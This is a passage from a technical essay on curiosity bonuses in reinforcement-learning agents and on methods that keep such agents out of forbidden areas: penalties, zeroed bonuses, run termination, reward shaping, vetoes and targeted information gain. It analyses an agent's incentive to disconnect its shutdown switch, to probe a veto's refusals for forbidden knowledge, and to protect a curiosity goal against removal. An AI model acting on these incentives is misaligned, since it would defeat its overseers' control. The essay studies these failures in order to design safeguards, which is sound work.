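An agent that calculates the value of information can conclude that it has explored enough. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. The safe action always earns 1/2. The doubtful action either earns 0 forever or starts earning 1 at some unknown step and continues to do so. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the doubtful action always earning 0, 1/4 to it earning 1 from the first step, and spreads the remaining 1/4 over later starting steps. The discount factor is 0.9, and values are scaled so that earning 1 at every step is worth 1.

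An agent that never tries the doubtful action has an expected value of 0.5. If it tries the action once at the start, and goes back to the safe one for good if the try fails, it expects

$$\tfrac14 \cdot 1 + \tfrac34 \cdot 0.9 \cdot 0.5 = 0.5875$$

The possible gain is large and lasting, and a failure costs the agent one step's reward, so trying is better.

Now suppose that the agent tries the doubtful action at step 100 and earns nothing. The action can't have started paying by then, and the probability that it ever will is down to 1/103. Another try is worth at most

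$$\tfrac{102}{103} \cdot 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \approx 0.455$$

which is less than the 0.5 from staying with the safe action. The agent never tries again. By the same bound, a failed try as early as step 9 would be enough to end its exploration. Cohen and colleagues compare particular policies and don't work out the best one, but the comparison shows that a Bayesian agent can rationally stop while it is still uncertain. They consider this reasonable, given their theorem that agents which explore thoroughly enough tend to come to harm in dangerous environments.

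A curiosity bonus does not depend on this calculation. Suppose the agent gets a count bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ for each action and has taken the safe action a thousand times and the doubtful one twice. Trying the doubtful action a third time would earn a bonus of 0.58, while the safe action would earn 0.5 from the task plus a bonus of 0.03. The agent would try the doubtful action again even if that action were certain to earn nothing from the task.

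The two motives also lead to different choices about the forbidden coin F. With the count bonus at full weight, the agent would flip F immediately. Suppose instead that it has no bonus and its task is to get as many heads as possible, and treat the permitted coin A's chance of heads as exactly 0.89. One flip of F can't change which coin looks better, because even after heads the estimate for F would be only 2/3. Learning F's exact bias would add an average of about 0.006 heads per later flip, since there is only an 11% chance that F is the better coin and it would probably not be much better. With 50 flips left, that knowledge would add at most 0.3 heads on average, while flipping F once instead of A would lose 0.39, so the agent leaves F alone.

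If the task is short, then, the curiosity reward can be an agent's only incentive to break the ban. An agent with many thousands of flips ahead would eventually find F worth trying even without that reward.

Information can also stay valuable after the curiosity bonus for seeking it has nearly vanished. For example, a closed control room might have a display that shows a new reading every day, each as useful to the vaccine agent as the perfect test was. After 10,000 visits, the agent would earn a count bonus of only 0.01 for entering again, but that day's reading would still be worth 0.2.

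### Whether a reward in training becomes a goal

Designers can remove the curiosity bonus when training ends, but by then the system may have acquired curiosity as a goal of its own. This isn't certain, because the reward only adjusts the weights of the agent's network, and the trained agent may not pursue what the reward measured.

Alex Turner, who helped prove the theorem about power-seeking, argued in 2022 that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, which needn't include any wish for reward. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had learned something that went along with the reward in training. An agent trained with a novelty bonus might likewise learn to open doors without caring whether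 the rooms behind them are new.

Many bonuses also work in ways that make it harder for them to leave a lasting goal. The visit counts, or the copying network in random network distillation, are part of the training program, not the policy, so a frozen policy that sees only the current screen cannot tell which states are rare. And if the bonus shrinks as states become familiar, it is nearly gone by the end of training, when the task reward drives most of the changes to the policy.

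The case for a lasting goal is stronger when training covers many different environments. A habit of visiting particular places then doesn't help, and the agent earns the bonus through a general strategy of going wherever it hasn't been. An agent with a memory can apply that strategy without a visit count. For example, a language model can often see in its working memory which files it has already opened.

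Curiosity presumably evolved because it helped animals survive and reproduce, yet people came to value knowledge for its own sake. If Anyone Builds It allows that language models might turn useful strategies into final goals in the same way, and that an AI rewarded early on for random exploration might develop its own desires related to finding things out. But Yudkowsky and Soares think these would very probably not look like human curiosity, and they expect an AI's preferences in general to be only loosely related to what its designers trained it for. If they are right, designers can't tell whether a system has such desires from whether it was trained with a curiosity bonus. The essay reports no experiments that test these predictions.

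Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation. That seems likely only if the AI values curiosity as a means to something else. By their own reasoning, an agent uses its current goals to judge any change to them. An agent that wanted discovery for its own sake would expect to discover less after the change, so it would refuse. A curiosity drive that has become a final goal might therefore be hard to remove, much as Ring and Orseau's knowledge seeker protects its own code.

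It is hard to tell after the fact which training produced a behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of AI incidents to ask whether particular reinforcement-learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Researchers could compare two frozen systems that differ only in whether they received a curiosity bonus during training. They would give both a task that nothing in a closed room could help with. If the system trained with the bonus entered the room more often, the bonus had a lasting effect. To find out whether that effect was a goal or only a habit of opening doors, they could repeat the test with a room that the system had to find an unfamiliar way to enter.

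## Penalties, zeroed bonuses and vetoes for a no-go area

Designers who keep a curiosity reward can stop it from drawing the agent into a closed area by penalizing entry, giving no bonus inside, ending the run when the agent enters, rewriting the bonus so that it cancels out over time, or blocking actions that lead into the area. All of these methods need a test for whether something belongs to the area, and writing that test may be harder than choosing a method.

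### Charging for entry

The simplest remedy subtracts a fixed amount $p$ whenever the agent is in the no-go area $\mathcal{N}$:

$$r_t = r^{e}_t + \beta\, r^{i}_t - p\,\mathbb{1}[s_t \in \mathcal{N}]$$

The last symbol is 1 inside the area and 0 outside. Suppose that nobody has flipped any of the four coins, and that the agent earns only the count bonus, at full weight, and always takes the flip that earns the most. With a penalty of 0.5, the first flip of F earns 0.5, while a permitted coin earns 1, 0.71, 0.58, 0.5 and 0.45 for its first five flips. The agent therefore flips A, B and C four times each before it flips F.

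The second flip of F earns 0.21 after the penalty, so the agent returns to F after flipping each permitted coin 23 times. The third flip earns 0.08, and the agent makes it after 167 flips of each permitted coin. It never flips F a fourth time because that would earn nothing. The penalty has reduced the flips of F to three, but a single visit to a forbidden area can be enough to contaminate a room or answer a yes-or-no question.

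A penalty of 1 cancels the bonus for the first flip, and the permitted coins always earn something, so an agent that looks one step ahead never flips F. But suppose F leads to ten new topics that nobody has labelled as closed. Entering earns nothing after the penalty, but the next ten steps earn 1 each, for a total of 10. If A, B and C have already been flipped 100 times each, spending those eleven steps on them would earn about 1.1 in total. The penalty would have to be nearly 10 to deter an agent that plans that far ahead. The designers can't calculate this figure in advance, because it depends on what lies beyond an area they have never explored.

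A penalty that is large enough at the start can also become too small later if the program rescales the bonus, as random network distillation does. Designers can avoid this by subtracting the penalty before the rescaling, so that the rescaling applies to both.

Instead of choosing a penalty, designers can set a budget for violations and let the program find the penalty that keeps the agent within it:

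$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here $c_t$ is a cost, for example 1 for each step inside the area, and $d$ is the budget. Typically the program raises the weight on the cost while the agent exceeds the budget and lowers it afterwards, so the agent has to break the rule before the penalty becomes large enough. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, point out that one popular algorithm of this kind finds a safe policy only at the end of training and may be unsafe until then.

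The cost limits in standard tests are also high. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026), the limit is 25, which would allow 25 violations per run if each one cost 1. That may suit a robot that bumps into furniture, but not one that works next to live virus samples. The paper's method adds a learned cost near where earlier violations happened, and did better than fixed extra costs of 3, 5 or 15. It can't help with an area the agent has never entered, since there are no earlier violations to learn from.

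### Paying nothing inside

Designers can instead leave the task reward alone and switch off the bonus inside the area:

$$r_t = r^{e}_t + \beta\, r^{i}_t\,\mathbb{1}[s_t \notin \mathcal{N}]$$

In an earlier example, a plan through a closed area earned 0.8 in task reward and 0.9 in bonus, while a permitted plan earned 1.0 and 0.1. If the closed plan's whole bonus came from inside the area, zeroing the bonus there leaves that plan with 0.8. The permitted plan earns at least 1.0 whatever the value of $\beta$, so the agent takes it. But the agent is now roughly indifferent to the area, and it would go in if the task reward were high enough. With $\beta = 1$, a task reward of 1.2 for the closed plan would be enough, because the permitted plan earns 1.1.

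The indifference is only approximate, because the agent could be earning a bonus elsewhere while it is in the area. An agent that has flipped A, B and C 100 times each forgoes a bonus of about 0.1 by flipping F instead, so it is slightly averse to F. This aversion fades as the permitted coins become familiar.

Zeroing the bonus in a closed area can backfire in programs that subtract the average bonus, as the method for designing antiviral molecules does, because familiar topics then earn a negative bonus. If another flip of A earns −0.3, a flip of F at zero is better, so the agent enters the closed area. To make the agent indifferent, the bonus inside would have to equal what the agent would earn by staying outside.

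Zeroing also leaves the bonus unchanged just outside the labelled area. The agent still earns 1 for each of the ten unlabelled topics beyond F, and it now incurs no penalty for passing through F to reach them. If the designers labelled the containment room but forgot the freezer behind it, for example, the agent would still earn the full bonus for exploring the freezer.

### Ending the run on entry

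In the third approach, the program stops the run as soon as the agent enters the no-go area. The agent loses everything it would have earned in the rest of the run, so the designers don't have to choose the size of the penalty. Suppose the agent has 100 flips left and has already flipped A, B and C 100 times each. Another 100 flips of those coins would earn about 9.3 in count bonuses. One flip of F would earn 1 and end the run, so the agent stays out.

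This deterrent shrinks as the run nears its end. With 11 flips left, the permitted coins would earn only about 0.96 in total, so the agent flips F. The deterrent can become an attraction if the ordinary reward is negative. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, the agent loses one point per step until it drives a car up a hill or 200 steps have passed. If entering a closed area ended the run, an agent that entered on the first step would save up to 199 points.

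The designers therefore also have to choose what the agent receives when the run ends. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) gives a principled way to choose this. Its agent explores until it has nearly used up its safety budget, then hands control to a cautious policy known to be safe. When the agent practises in its learned model of the world, the simulated run ends at that point, and the agent receives a deliberately low estimate of what the cautious policy would have earned from there. Earlier methods left designers to tune this number.

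An agent that expects to lose future reward by entering F also has a reason to disconnect the shutdown switch. With the switch disconnected, 100 flips of F would earn about 18.6, compared with 9.3 for the permitted coins, so the agent would give up as much as 9.3 in reward to disconnect it. The causal-indifference method described earlier would remove this incentive, but it would also make the agent ignore the shutdown that entering F causes, so the threat would no longer keep it out.

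### Bonuses that cancel out

Designers who worry that a bonus will distort the agent's final behaviour can pay it in a form that adds up to nothing. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, build on a result that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999. The designers give each state a number called its potential, $\Phi(s)$, and pay the agent for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$:

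$$r^{\text{shape}} = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a run of $N$ steps, nearly all the terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the run never ends, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. If it does end, the designers set the potential of the last state to zero. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent can't change that, so the extra reward doesn't change which policy is best.

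Suppose F has a potential of 1, everything else has a potential of 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The agent earns 0.99 for entering F. If it leaves on the next step, it loses 1, which is worth 0.99 after discounting. If it stays, it loses 0.01 per step, and these losses also add up to 0.99 after discounting. The visit earns nothing overall in either case, so an agent that finds the best policy is indifferent to F.

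A reward of this form can't attract the agent in the long run, and by the same calculation it can't enforce a ban. If designers gave F a potential of −1 to keep the agent away, the agent would lose 0.99 on entering and get it back on leaving.

Curiosity bonuses don't fit the original formula because they depend on everything the agent has seen so far. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues extend it by paying the bonus $r^i_t$ as usual and taking it all back at the last step of the run:

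$$\tilde r^{\,i}_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2} \gamma^{\,n+1-N}\, r^{i}_n$$

If the agent flips F at the start of a three-step run and gets a bonus of 1, the conversion subtracts $1/0.99^2$, or about 1.02, two steps later, which equals the bonus after discounting. The conversion works for any bonus that doesn't depend on the agent's future actions, which includes prediction error and random network distillation but not empowerment.

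The method takes the bonus back late so that the learner has trouble noticing that the bonus is worthless, and the bonus still guides exploration. Forbes and colleagues say that the agent will seek these rewards in the short term and discard them in the long term. If F is a real room, seeking them means entering it.

One test used a version of the converted bonus that also subtracts the average bonus. In a small grid world, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and the bonus fell with each visit to a square. In the setting where the bonus distorted the best policy most often, the agent reached a stable policy after 1.26 million steps with the converted bonus, and that policy took 51 moves per run on average. With the ordinary bonus, the agent needed 6.07 million steps to reach a stable policy, which took 62 moves. Without a bonus, the agent never solved the task.

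*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method failed in Montezuma's Revenge, a much harder game, where an agent with the converted bonus never scored a point. The deduction at the last step grows exponentially with the length of the run. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 steps, a bonus of 1 at the start requires a deduction of about 23,000 at the end. *Generalized Reward Matching*, a broader method introduced in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), can take the bonus back sooner, but it also scored below plain random network distillation. A third method faded the bonus to zero halfway through training, and its scores dropped sharply as the bonus disappeared.

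ADOPS uses the agent's estimates of future task reward. It lowers the bonus for an action only when the bonus would make that action look better than one that is actually better for the task. A variant that introduces this correction gradually during training beat plain random network distillation, with a p-value of 0.038 over 20 runs of each.

ADOPS may make a small penalty sufficient. Suppose the designers add a penalty of 0.01 for flipping F to the task reward, and the bonus for the flip is 1. If flipping F and not flipping it lead to the same later rewards, ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 0.01, so not flipping F remains the better choice. The penalty then has to outweigh only what the agent could gain for its task, however large the bonus. But the correction relies on the agent's estimate of how much reward it would lose by flipping F, which may be poor if it has never been penalised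 there. The gradual variant, which performed best, leaves the bonus uncorrected early in training, when the agent explores most.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object to taking the bonus back at the end of each run, because information doesn't lose its value when a run ends. They instead treat what the agent knows as part of its state, so the potential $\phi$ depends on its whole history $h_t$:

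$$r^{\text{shape}}_t = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

Information gain fits this form when $\gamma = 1$ and the potential is the negative entropy of the agent's beliefs, which rises as the agent becomes more certain. They prove that if the potential never falls and has an upper limit, the best policy with the bonus eventually comes as close as you like to the best policy without it. This happens because a potential near its limit can rise only a little, so there is hardly any bonus left to earn.

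In one test, an agent could pull any of 100 levers, only one of which paid out. Its bonus was based on a potential, the number of different levers it had tried. With this bonus, the agent tried more levers than it did without one, and still settled on the lever that paid. But a bonus for varied recent choices kept it switching between the paying lever and the others.

The word "eventually" in the theorem matters for a closed area, because the bonus runs out only after the agent has tried F. If the potential is the number of different coins the agent has flipped, an obedient agent stays at three out of four, and its first flip of F would still raise the potential by 1. Designers could leave F out of the count, but that amounts to zeroing the bonus for F.

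The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates plain novelty bonuses from bonuses converted so that they don't change the best policy. But the conversion protects only the final policy, so an agent that trains in the real laboratory could still enter the no-go area while it learns.

### Vetoes

A veto leaves the rewards alone and removes the forbidden actions. *Guardian* (2025) describes this as a yes-or-no test, $g(s,a)$, outside the agent. In each state the agent can choose only from the actions that pass:

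$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{\,a : g(s,a) = 1\,\}$$

With a veto, the size of the bonus no longer matters, because the agent can't flip F even for a bonus of a million. If the test is right and the agent can't tamper with it, this is the only remedy so far that keeps the agent out both during and after training.

It matters whether the program applies the test before or after the agent chooses. *Guardian* applies it before, so the agent chooses only among permitted actions. A safety filter lets the agent choose freely and then replaces an unsafe choice. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) warns that such filters can lead to "arbitrarily bad exploration". An agent seeking F's bonus would propose flipping F, and the filter would substitute another action. F's bonus would still be 1 at the next step, so the agent could spend its whole run proposing F.

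A veto is also less reliable against a curious agent than you would expect from its error rate. Suppose the agent considers 1,000 plans, ten of which enter the closed area, and the test misses each of those ten with a probability of 10%. A plan picked at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering the area unnoticed. But a curious agent ranks all ten forbidden plans above the rest, so it will choose a forbidden plan if the test misses at least one, which has a 65% chance of happening. Setting the bonus to zero inside the area would help only if it used a different test from the veto, because with the same test, any plan the veto missed would also keep its bonus.

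Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a veto that relies on judgement instead of a fixed list. They want to build a "Scientist AI", a system that explains what it observes and estimates probabilities but has no goals to pursue in the world. It would have two parts, a world model that generates theories and a program that answers questions using them. When an agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms, and the designers' tolerance for risk would decide whether the action went ahead. In symbols, the action passes if

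$$P(\text{harm} \mid a) \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the tolerance. If the tolerance is 1 in 10,000 and the Scientist AI knows so little about the containment room that it puts the risk at 1 in 100, it blocks the agent. Ignorance of a place, which raises a novelty bonus, can therefore count as a reason to stay out. This depends on the system being honest about its uncertainty. An overconfident system might give the room a low risk because it had never seen anything go wrong there.

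The rule only covers harm, so it would allow a robot to cross the containment room if it could do so safely. If the designers want to keep the robot out regardless, they have to base the rule on the probability that an action enters the area.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that the system's predictions can be turned into designs for experiments, so that scientific discovery wouldn't need reinforcement-learning agents. That would remove the learner that a curiosity reward trains, but the system might still favour closed areas. Experiments are commonly ranked by expected information gain, which would put the first flip of F far ahead of another flip of A. The list would go to people, who could cross F off. If an automated laboratory ran whatever was at the top, the system as a whole would behave like the knowledge-seeking agent, even though no part of it had a goal. The designers would have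 to apply the harm test to the recommendations as well as to the actions of other agents.

The Scientist AI is a research plan, so there is no evidence yet on how often its vetoes would be right. Bengio and colleagues also mention cruder limits on agents, such as restricting their range of actions or how far ahead they plan. A shorter planning horizon would help with the earlier penalty of 1, which failed only because the agent could plan ten steps beyond F.

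### Curious agents with safety limits

Some researchers have built agents that have both a curiosity reward and a safety constraint. ActSafe, the program that As and colleagues developed, learns a model of its environment along with a measure of how uncertain the model is at each point. It uses this uncertainty twice. The agent earns a bonus for going where the model is uncertain, but it may only follow policies that would stay within the cost limit under every model that fits the data so far:

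$$\max_{\pi}\,\max_{f}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \lVert \sigma(s_t,a_t)\rVert\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{f'} J_c(\pi, f') \le d$$

Here $f$ and $f'$ are models that fit the data, $\sigma$ is the uncertainty, and $J_c$ is the expected total cost. The agent uses an optimistic estimate of what it will learn and a pessimistic estimate of the cost. An unfamiliar place therefore has a high bonus but stays off limits until evidence from nearby shows that it is safe.

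As and colleagues ran ActSafe for ten episodes on two simple control problems, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, and it incurred no safety costs. An agent with the same kind of curiosity but no constraint exceeded the safety limit, as did a version of ActSafe that relied on its average model. ActSafe's caution lowered its final score on the task.

They then tested ActSafe on simulated robots that navigate by camera. On three tasks that give the agent no hint of where the goal is, ActSafe far outperformed an agent without curiosity and broke the safety limit once. This is good evidence that curiosity and safety limits can work together. However, in the camera tests the agent first collected 200,000 steps of data, less than 5% of the total, without any direct penalty for unsafe behaviour. The theory also requires a starting set of policies known to be safe, and a known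 cost for every state and action.

The guided-exploration method of Yang and colleagues confines the unsafe learning to a simulator or a controlled laboratory. There, a "guide" agent earns a novelty reward for moving to states far from its present one, while learning to keep its safety costs below a limit. The guide then collects the first data in the real environment and teaches a second agent, which learns the actual task. In their experiments, the second agent stayed within the limit and learned faster than one that started from scratch. The simulator has to reproduce everything that matters for safety, so simulating a containment room requires someone to have already worked out what is dangerous in it.

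*Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) argues against rewarding random actions in teams of agents under strict safety limits, and rewards unfamiliar observations instead. This avoids accidents caused by random movement, but a closed area is unfamiliar to the agents, so the reward can draw them toward it.

In all these experiments, the cost marked a physical hazard or a limit on movement, and the designers could define it in advance. None of the experiments made an area off-limits because of what the agent might learn there.

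### Drawing the boundary

Every remedy above requires someone to specify what is in the closed area. This is easy for a room, but with a forbidden question, designers have to decide which things are off limits when nobody has examined them.

One answer is to set a wide margin around the forbidden area. *AutoCost* (2023) tested this in a simulated robot task. When the designers penalized the robot for entering a margin three times as wide around each hazard, it stopped breaking the rules altogether but earned much less reward than it did with a cost function evolved by the AutoCost program. In the virology laboratory, the equivalent might be to close all research on how flu spreads, including work that a vaccine depends on.

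Designers can also let the agent infer which areas are forbidden from what experts do. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) does this with a method called SafeQIL. In one of its tests, SafeQIL and a rival method both still had a cost of about 56, but SafeQIL's reward was −0.62 while the rival's fell to −9.05. Demonstrations also don't show why the experts kept away. A virologist may avoid an experiment because it is forbidden, because it is boring or because she never thought of it, and the records of her work look the same in all three cases.

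Suppose instead that the designers want to ban only the dangerous experiments. A bird virus has 200 candidate mutations, and four of them together let it spread between mammals. A veto that blocks only experiments on those four must encode which four they are. An agent can therefore identify them by proposing an experiment on each mutation and noting which ones the veto refuses. If it started with no idea which four they were, it would gain about 26 bits of information without running a forbidden experiment. An agent with an information-gain reward would be rewarded for learning this from the refusals.

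The designers can hide the four by blocking harmless mutations along with them:

| Mutations the veto blocks | Harmless mutations blocked | Bits the agent learns from the refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 26 |
| 50 | 46 | 8 |
| 200 | 196 | 0 |

The figures assume that the agent knows there are four such mutations and at first thinks every set of four equally likely. Each row trades useful research against secrecy. Designers can use the first two rows only if they already know which four mutations matter, so somebody must have done the forbidden research. If nobody has, the only safe ban covers all 200.

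Designers who do have the list could limit how much the agent learns from it by stopping the run at the first refusal. The agent would then learn at most one of the four mutations before a person stepped in, provided it couldn't restart with its notes intact.

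## Rewarding information about permitted questions only

Most of the remedies so far require designers to describe the forbidden area. Designers can instead list the questions the agent should answer and reward information gain (how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs) only on those questions. The agent then gets no reward for learning the answer to a forbidden question, however little anyone knows about it, as long as that answer has no bearing on the listed questions.

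Rewarding an agent only for information about permitted questions can still encourage forbidden experiments. Questions in the same field tend to be related, so a forbidden experiment may be the best way to answer a permitted question. Designers can fix the reward by calculating it as if the questions were unrelated, or by penalizing the agent for what it learns about the forbidden question.

### Targets and nuisances

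The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 that scientists should choose the experiment with the highest expected information gain. Often they care about only some of the unknowns that affect the result. Statisticians call these the target parameters, and call the rest nuisance parameters (the noise level of an instrument, for example). Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu (2026), in *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments*, give the gain for the targets alone:

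$$\mathcal{I}(u) = H(\theta_T) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(\theta_T \mid y, u)\big]$$

Here $u$ is the set-up of the experiment, $y$ is its result, $\theta_T$ are the target parameters and $H$ is entropy. The formula gives the expected fall in uncertainty about the targets, so learning about a nuisance parameter is rewarded only if it helps reduce that uncertainty.

Leaving out information about the nuisance parameters can change which experiment is best. In a toy problem from *A layered multiple importance sampling scheme for focused optimal Bayesian experimental design* (2019), the experimenter chooses a setting between 0 and 1. The best setting is 1/2 if information about every unknown counts, and 1 if only information about the parameter of interest does.

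Machine-learning researchers use the same idea to decide which examples people should label for a model. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, found that a reward for information about all of a model's parameters can pick out "the most obscure, least relevant inputs". They propose expected predictive information gain (EPIG), which counts only information about the cases that the model will have to predict:

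$$\text{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\big[\,I(y;\, y_* \mid x, x_*)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is an example that somebody could label and $y$ is its label. $x_*$ is a case drawn at random from the ones that matter, and $y_*$ is the label the model must predict for it. $I$ is mutual information, as in the formula for empowerment. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the measure back to David MacKay, who introduced it in 1992 under another name.

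Bickford Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case where a model has to predict a curve between 0 and 1 but keeps taking measurements further and further away. The information it gains about the whole curve grows without limit, while the information it gains about the part between 0 and 1 falls to zero. In their experiments, the untargeted reward also did worse as the pool of examples grew, because a larger pool contains more unusual examples. EPIG, the targeted reward, often led to better predictions, especially when much of the pool was irrelevant. Designers therefore have a practical reason to target an agent's curiosity even if they haven't banned anything.

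For a research agent, $x_*$ stands for the permitted questions and $x$ for the available experiments. *When, Where, How* (2026), which applies the measure to models that predict from tables of data, points out that the gain is zero exactly when no possible label would change the prediction. A forbidden experiment therefore has zero gain only if none of its possible results would change any forecast about a permitted question.

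### Two related questions

Suppose the virology laboratory's agent is allowed to study question A, whether a vaccine design works against a certain flu strain. Question F, whether the strain can spread between mammals, is forbidden. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and the two answers agree with probability 0.9.

The agent has a permitted test of A that is right 80% of the time. The information it gives about A is

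$$1 - h(0.8) = 0.278 \text{ bits}, \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A perfectly accurate experiment on F gives the agent one bit of information about F, for which it gets no reward. But F's answer matches A's 90% of the time, so the experiment also gives $1 - h(0.9) = 0.531$ bits about A. An agent rewarded only for learning about A would therefore prefer the forbidden experiment.

Using a different measure of uncertainty doesn't help. Hu and colleagues, whose InfoReasoner program rewards useful searches, prove that a better source of information never brings a smaller reward under any measure that meets a few basic conditions. The look at F, which is right 90% of the time, is a better source on A than the permitted test, which is right 80% of the time, because adding random errors to the first would make it equivalent to the second. Designers could reverse this ranking by giving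 the agent a permitted test that is right more than 90% of the time, if one exists.

### Cutting the link

One fix is to compute the reward from a model in which A and F are unrelated. The program keeps the real accuracy of the permitted test but replaces the 90% agreement between the answers with 50%. Looking at F then earns 0, and the permitted test still earns 0.278.

The repair changes only the reward, so the permitted test still gives the agent 0.173 bits about F, because its result matches the true answer to F with probability $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. The agent neither gains nor loses reward for those bits, so it doesn't seek or avoid them.

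*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, by Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, applies a similar repair to influence. The method uses a diagram of how an action affects the reward and ignores every effect that passes through a "delicate" part of the world. It relies on a test from *Agent Incentives* (2021), which says that an agent making one decision can have an incentive to control something as a means to reward if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through that thing to the reward. In the two-question example, the chain runs from the look, through the agent's beliefs about F and then its beliefs about A, to the reward. The program can break this chain by holding the beliefs about F at their starting value when it computes the reward.

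In the river example from the same paper, the agent that takes the long way round earns 1 instead of 10. The agent with the cut link gives up a smaller share of its reward, earning 0.278 bits on its first experiment instead of 0.531.

The cut also resembles one of the indifference methods that Stuart Armstrong and others developed to stop agents from manipulating their own rewards. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes "effective disbelief", which makes an agent behave as if some event could never happen. The designers give the agent a fixed reward whenever the event occurs. Its actions can't change its reward in that case, so it plans only for cases where the event doesn't occur.

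Designers could use this trick to cut the link between A and F. Suppose the agent trains in many simulated laboratories and earns a reward for forecasting A accurately. When the answers to A and F disagree, the reward always counts. When they agree, the designers replace it with a fixed amount a random eight times out of nine. Agreement is nine times as common as disagreement overall, so this makes the two equally common among the runs where the reward counts. Looking at F then doesn't help the agent forecast A, while the permitted test is still right 80% of the time.

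Deciding which runs count, though, requires knowing the answer to F. In a simulation, the designers know the answer because they choose it, but the answer to a real question can't be known if nobody is allowed to investigate it. Computing the gain directly from a model without the link avoids this problem.

### When the indifference holds

Cutting the link makes the agent indifferent to F only if, among other conditions, the program uses the altered beliefs for the whole run. Suppose the program gives no reward for the look at F but then scores the permitted test against the agent's real beliefs. After the look, the agent is already 90% sure of A, so the test earns only 0.105 bits instead of 0.278. The look therefore reduces its later reward by 0.173 bits, which makes it averse to F. To avoid this, the program needs two sets of beliefs, a real one for the agent's work and an altered one for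 its reward.

The cut must also cover everything in the closed area that bears on A. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) shows how a similar repair fails when it misses something. In its example, a game matches new players against opponents with expensive weapons so that the players will buy those weapons. To stop this, the designers have the program predict purchases as if each player's opinion of the weapons had never changed. But a player who loses to an expensive mace also learns how to use a mace. The designers didn't hold that skill fixed, so the program can predict the purchase from it and keep choosing the same opponents.

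In the laboratory, the containment room might hold a freezer log from which anyone could work out F. If the designers cut the link to the experiment on F but forgot the log, the agent would still earn 0.531 bits for reading it.

Researchers who had developed the original method replied to Armstrong and Gorman that it removes the program's incentive to change the players' opinions, but that the opinions may still change as a side effect. Armstrong answered that the danger is greater than that, because the program can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the opinions on purpose.

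Another condition is that the agent can't influence F's answer. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), by Jessica Taylor and Chris Olah, describes an early method of this kind. In its example, an AI's options include shutting itself down and making ten paperclips, and making the paperclips causes people to press its shutdown button. The AI scores points for paperclips if nobody presses the button, and for shutting itself down if somebody does. If it ignores its own effect on the button, its best strategy is to choose each of these two options half the time. It then scores zero every time, because people press the button when it makes paperclips and don't press it when it shuts itself down.

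An agent can also exploit the pretence. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* proposes a simpler method that treats the button as independent of the AI's actions. A later comment on it describes an AI that enters a lottery and arranges for the button to be pressed if it loses. If the AI's calculation fixes the chance of an unpressed button at one half, the AI counts on winning half the time, because the button stays unpressed only if it wins.

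Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event "unriggable" if the agent's choices can't change its probability. Whether a flu strain can spread between mammals is unriggable because it is a fact of biology, but an agent that can order samples can affect whether the freezer contains a particular one.

Finally, the cut affects only the curiosity reward, so the agent may still want F's answer for its task.

### Charging for what leaks

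The other repair keeps the real relation between the questions and subtracts a multiple of what the agent learns about F:

$$r = I(A;O) - \lambda\, I(F;O)$$

Here $O$ is what the agent observes and $\lambda$ is the charge for each bit about F. The rewards for the two experiments are then:

| | Permitted test of A | Look at F |
|---|---|---|
| Information about A | 0.278 | 0.531 |
| Information about F | 0.173 | 1.000 |
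| Reward for A alone | 0.278 | 0.531 |
| Reward with the link cut | 0.278 | 0 |
| Reward with a charge of 0.5 | 0.191 | 0.031 |
| Reward with a charge of 1 | 0.105 | −0.469 |
| Reward with a charge of 2 | −0.068 | −1.469 |

The agent prefers the permitted test once the charge is above about 0.31. Above about 1.6, even the permitted test has a negative reward, so the agent stops studying A.

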